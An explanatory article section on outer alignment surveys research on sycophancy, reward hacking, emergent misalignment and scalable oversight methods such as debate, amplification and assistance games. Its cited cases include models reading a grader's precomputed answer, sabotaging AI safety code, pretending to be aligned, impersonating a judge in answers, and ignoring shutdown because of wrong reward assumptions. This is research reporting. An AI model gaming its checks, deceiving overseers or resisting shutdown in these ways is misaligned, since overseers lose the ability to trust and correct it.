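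A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

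OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company's intent was lost when it turned the document into scores. The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. Users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive numbers. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the objective was wrong.

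### Reward hacking in frontier models

Programs that check code or mathematical answers seem harder to fool than people, but they can check very little of what developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A model that can edit files and run commands can also interfere with the check.

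METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent of attempts at a larger and more varied set of software tasks. In the first set, models could often see how the scoring worked. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program, but it searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, then returned that answer. When METR described such a case to o3 and asked whether the behavior matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no ten times out of ten, so it evidently could tell that the behavior went against the user's intent.

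The rates in 2026 are lower but vary widely by task. One of Anthropic's tests uses coding problems that have no honest solution. According to the summary of Anthropic's system card in *Reward Hacking*, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent of these, and 20.0 percent when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 and 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rates were 13.3 percent without the instruction and 3.8 percent with it. Opus 4.6's were 24.0 and 31.6 percent, so the instruction didn't help. Since a model can succeed at these tasks only by cheating, the rates are weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary work.

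In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and found that the agents seemed mainly focused on how the test would score them. OpenAI later built a test with similar temptations, and the AI publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cheated in 0.0 percent of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in, was not encouraged that several specific misbehaviors had gone from high rates in GPT-5.6 to almost none in Astra. A rate can fall that far because the model is no longer motivated to cheat, or because training covered situations very like the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

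None of these tests can show whether the cause is a wrong objective or bad generalization, because the scores in a test are not the rewards the model was trained on. The most likely explanation is that flawed checks in training rewarded some hacks (a wrong objective) and the model carried the habit over to new tasks (bad generalization). Confirming this would require the training records.

### Whether a wrong reward determines what a model becomes

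In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

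After the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be better aligned than it was. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in many agentic tasks. The model learned to hack because the objective was wrong, and it then generalized badly from that objective to sabotage and pretense.

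The researchers then repeated the training with the same reward but added a line to the prompt saying that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of cases, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that cheats when its cheating breaks instructions, but not when it has permission, because it is then following instructions. The same reward for the same behavior can therefore produce quite different models, which fits Turner's view of reward as a tool for shaping cognition.

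*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports the reverse, a good reward with a bad result. The researchers collected a model's answers to coding problems using a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed every answer that hacked. They trained the model on the remaining answers without that prompt. It hacked more than before, apparently because the reasoning behind those answers had dwelt on hacking. Every outcome in training was correct, so by that standard this is purely bad generalization. It would also be an inner failure under Byrnes's rule.

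Some of the same researchers used this effect to reduce misbehavior in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal et al., December 2025). They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged misbehavior, then trained the model as if it had written them in reply to a prompt that allowed misbehavior. The model learned to behave well even when the prompt allowed it to misbehave. This reduced sycophancy, lying to users and code written specially to pass incorrect tests. The flawed training signal stayed the same, but better generalization prevented part of the harm.

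Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen. In one experiment, a model checked a user's answers to one-digit additions, and its reward depended on a number s, the evaluator's suggestibility:

- Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1.
- Approving a wrong answer earned s.
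- Approving a right answer earned 1 or s, whichever was larger.
- Rejecting a right answer earned 0.

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A model trained without the labels approved 47.9 percent of the wrong answers. Models trained with the labels and given a label of zero at the test approved 21.6 percent on average, though three of the nine training runs failed and their models remained sycophantic. A control with randomly shuffled labels showed no benefit.

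The training rewards make this result less surprising. If s is spread evenly over its range, its average is 1, so a model that can't see s gets as much reward by approving everything as by checking the sums. A model that can see s learns that honest checking gets more reward whenever s is below 1. The wrong objective therefore rewarded the intended behavior in some cases, and the labels let the model identify those cases and extend the behavior to s = 0.

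In their second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted responses, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0 percent before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the decline. Good generalization partly made up for a wrong objective, at least according to ratings from a model in the same family as the one that wrote the training responses.

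### Misbehavior that appears only in some contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to distrust remedies that look successful in ordinary tests. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. The new study examined three remedies for this effect: mixing in harmless training data, adding harmless training afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

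All three worked on the standard test questions, but the misbehavior came back when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in the standard test, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code. A model trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations did much better, though the coding format still raised its rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41 percent.

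Inoculation prompting can also leave a model prone to the unwanted behavior when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous-looking facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without this prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never identified as Hitler, compared with 31 percent of the time after training without inoculation. When tested with the prompt, they nearly always did, and many still did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the behavior, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording.

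These cases combine a wrong objective with bad generalization. The model learned something from the training data that the developers wouldn't want, and extended it to unrelated questions when the context resembled the training. The remedies mainly reduced the range of contexts in which this happened.

Most of these experiments trained models on text from another source, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences. When they trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt was 11.6 percent if the model had written the answers itself and 21.6 percent if another model had. With self-written answers, misalignment disappeared under prompts that were merely similar to the inoculation prompt. Including reasoning also helped. But Qwen3-32B got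 no such protection from training on its own answers, so developers who rely on inoculation still need to test their models with prompts that resemble the training environments.

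## Proposed ways to train on a better objective

People who watched the CoastRunners boat circle its lagoon could see that the reward was wrong and change it. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that outer alignment becomes hard when people can no longer read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable, because developers need that check to keep correcting the objective. A system smarter than its overseers may do things they can't follow, with flaws too subtle for them to notice. In late 2025 he thought models hadn't reached this point. Their transcripts could be long and tedious to review, but people could still understand them.

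Methods for judging the work of more capable systems are called scalable oversight. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling all use AI systems to help people judge. In assistance games, the AI system instead treats the objective as unknown and must learn it from people.

Hubinger's earlier *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) applies four tests to each proposal:

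- Outer alignment: would people like a model that really did optimize the objective?
- Inner alignment: will training produce such a model?
- Training competitiveness: could a team that is ahead of its rivals afford the method without losing its lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

The last two are included because a safe method won't stop others from building a dangerous system if nobody can afford it or if the system it produces is useless.

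### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes rewarding models for winning arguments. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most useful true things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport, but Alice had a reason to mention it because it could help her win. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's first answer.

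The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, honesty is the best way to win, even on questions the judge couldn't have answered alone.

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast but limited computer program. A single model can convince this judge only of answers that are quick to check, which correspond to the class of problems called NP. Two debaters who play perfectly can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

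Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can do this. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is right, so Bob challenges the three. She divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. After two more divisions she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. For a range of a trillion numbers, this takes about 40 divisions.

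The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the final small claim. Hubinger considers debate outer aligned only if honest and helpful advice has the best chance of winning, and he calls whether it does "a very open question." Some true positions may need more complex arguments, which are harder to defend.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a more specific problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false, but doesn't know which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false claim either, so it can't show the judge where the argument fails. The judge can't reject every long argument in which someone suspects a hidden mistake, because that would also rule out many correct arguments.

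*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes each side's task. Alice still breaks the question into claims, but Bob only assigns each claim a probability. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Bob suspects an error he can't locate, he can lower many of the probabilities slightly. For example, if a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true and Bob gives each a 97 percent chance, the conclusion has less than a 5 percent chance. Alice can't show that any one of these figures is unreasonable unless she knows where the error is. The proof shows that Bob can do this using not much more computation than Alice.

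Bob's strategy also defeats some correct arguments. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. Otherwise the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, which is safe but unhelpful. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

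*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her claims to examine further. Suppose that a statement counts as true if most papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the statement is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error if he randomly picks one of the papers she counted as support. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one error could change the result and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so he objects that her argument is too sensitive.

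With the same odds at each of three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and about 190 debates are enough for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Checking everything at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 claims per split would take nearly a million checks. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, while the 2025 guarantee against dishonest arguments holds only on average. But their proof, like the earlier ones, assumes that the human answers the smallest questions correctly.

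### Experiments with debate

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even after the debate, judges were wrong more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Small groups that used weighted voting reached 65.3 percent.

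Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop may be due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as padding, needless jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical trick may work less well. But training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work, much as models trained with RLHF learned to write wrong answers that people approved.

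Training on debate has produced more encouraging results. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of its answers contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent. When the researchers also trained the model to criticize solutions and showed the judge these critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without critiques.

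In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They chose math because they could measure accuracy there. But on questions of value, a judge may find it harder to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

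Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a strong model and a weaker judge on coding and logic problems, without training any of the models. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

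### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, which Christiano developed, scores a model on how closely it imitates a person who has the model's help. Training repeats three steps:

1. A person answers difficult questions by passing parts of them to copies of the current model.
2. Developers train the model to give the same answers without the person.
3. The person starts again with copies of the improved model.

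Beth Barnes described the effect in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The first model imitates one person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can consult that model, and so on. If each person asks three sub-questions, the second model imitates a team of 4 people and the third a team of 13. The eleventh imitates a team of 88,573, though nobody ever has to assemble such a team. This process approaches an ideal called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an endless tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another.

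A model with a perfect score would give the same answers as HCH, so Hubinger concludes that the scheme is outer aligned if HCH is. He is fairly hopeful that HCH is aligned, because the tree consists entirely of people whom developers can choose and instruct. Some of them might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), he explained that with this scheme developers wouldn't have to define a good objective, because they could leave that question to the tree. He is less confident about a variant that rewards the model for the person's approval, because its ideal tree also contains models that may have learned to win approval in the wrong way.

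All of this assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones. Suppose a town wants to know whether an electric bus would be cheaper than a diesel bus over 12 years. The person in charge passes on three sub-questions:

- How much more do the electric bus and its charger cost? $250,000.
- How far does a bus travel in a year? 40,000 miles.
- How much does the electric bus save per mile? 50 cents.

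The third question can be split again, into forecasts of fuel prices, electricity prices and repairs. The savings come to 40,000 × $0.50 × 12 = $240,000, so the electric bus is slightly more expensive. But even when a question splits neatly, a small error in one part can change the answer. If the bus travels 10 percent farther than estimated, the savings are $264,000 and the electric bus is cheaper.

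Other questions don't divide neatly into smaller ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses one such question, whether a new AI system is safe. Some of the sub-questions, such as how much a certain experiment matters, are judgments on which experts disagree. The answers may also share errors. Suppose that ten papers each find the system safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20 percent. Existing versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling have no good way to account for shared errors when they combine the answers.

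Bowkis and colleagues still think that splitting a question is useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of research on AI safety. In an early experiment in 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei trained models by amplification on algorithmic problems. The results couldn't settle this question, because the person was replaced by a simple program that already contained a correct way to split each problem. Hubinger adds that some problems may require a flash of insight that no tree of people could reproduce. In that case amplification would not be performance-competitive, even if it was safe.

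### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018 as an extension of reward modeling for tasks that people can't evaluate unaided. One of their examples is designing a computer chip. Developers first train assistants on narrower jobs, such as measuring the chip's speed in simulation, estimating its heat output and looking for security flaws. People can judge this work more easily than a whole chip. People then use the assistants' reports to compare complete designs, and their choices train the reward model for the system that designs chips. That system could later help people evaluate something even more complicated.

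The score is therefore a prediction of what a well-assisted person would prefer. In amplification, the model copies the answer of a person with help, while here it can give any answer that such a person would rate highly. It can therefore find designs that no person would have thought of, but also designs that only look good. Hubinger calls the scheme's outer alignment "a very open question" for this reason. Its ideal tree contains both people and models that maximize learned rewards, and he finds it hard to predict what those models would do.

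Errors can also build up from one level to the next. If each level's judgments are right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake at any level spoils the final verdict, the verdict after five levels is right only 77 percent of the time. Shared errors could make this worse, since an assistant that overlooks a certain security flaw will help train a chip designer that is free to include it. People can catch some of these errors by checking a sample of the assistants' work, but only at levels where they are still able to check it.

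OpenAI tried a version of the idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized the summaries, and people could evaluate the later stages without reading the whole book. The model's summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books. Later experiments have tested single assistants more often than long chains of them. Elasky and colleagues review studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. They also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight, including debate. All four succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

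### Assistance games

Value learning is a general term for having AI systems learn what people want. Assistance games, which Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed, model this as a game between a person and an AI system. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a range of possible rewards and works out from the person's behavior which are more likely.

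The system's best strategy is to help where the person's wishes are clear and to ask or wait where they aren't. Approval is only evidence about the reward, so tricking the person into approving gains the system nothing. In theory, this avoids Turner's objection that a system trained to get high ratings will look for ways to fool its evaluator. Hubinger's 2020 overview doesn't assess assistance games. They seem to pass his outer alignment test by definition, since the reward is whatever the person wants, but only if the system correctly understands how people's behavior relates to their wishes.

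*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to explain why a system might let people turn it off. Suppose the system is considering an action and estimates a 60 percent chance that it is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct and can veto the action.

| The system's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
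|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The system leaves the decision to the person because the person knows something it doesn't, so the advantage of deferring shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, leaving the decision to them is worth 10p − 4. This is better than acting at once only if p is above 0.6, which is also the probability the system gives to the action being good. In this example, the system therefore defers only while it rates the person as more likely to be right than itself.

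A system with a wrong model of people can therefore be overconfident. If it mistakenly puts the chance that the action is good at 99 percent and estimates that the person is right 95 percent of the time, it will act without asking. The real expected value of acting is still 2, but asking this person would have been worth 5.5. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which gives examples of systems that ignore an instruction to shut down because their assumptions about the reward are wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial answer. A system can look for signs that its model doesn't fit the person's behavior, and lean toward obedience when it finds them. But this only works for errors that show up in the person's behavior before the system does something irreversible.

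For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant isn't told what the person wants to build. It uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, and it plans ahead with a search method based on the game-playing program AlphaZero. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. These people could see every block it placed and remove any they didn't want, but people may not be able to check and correct the work of a system smarter than they are in the same way.
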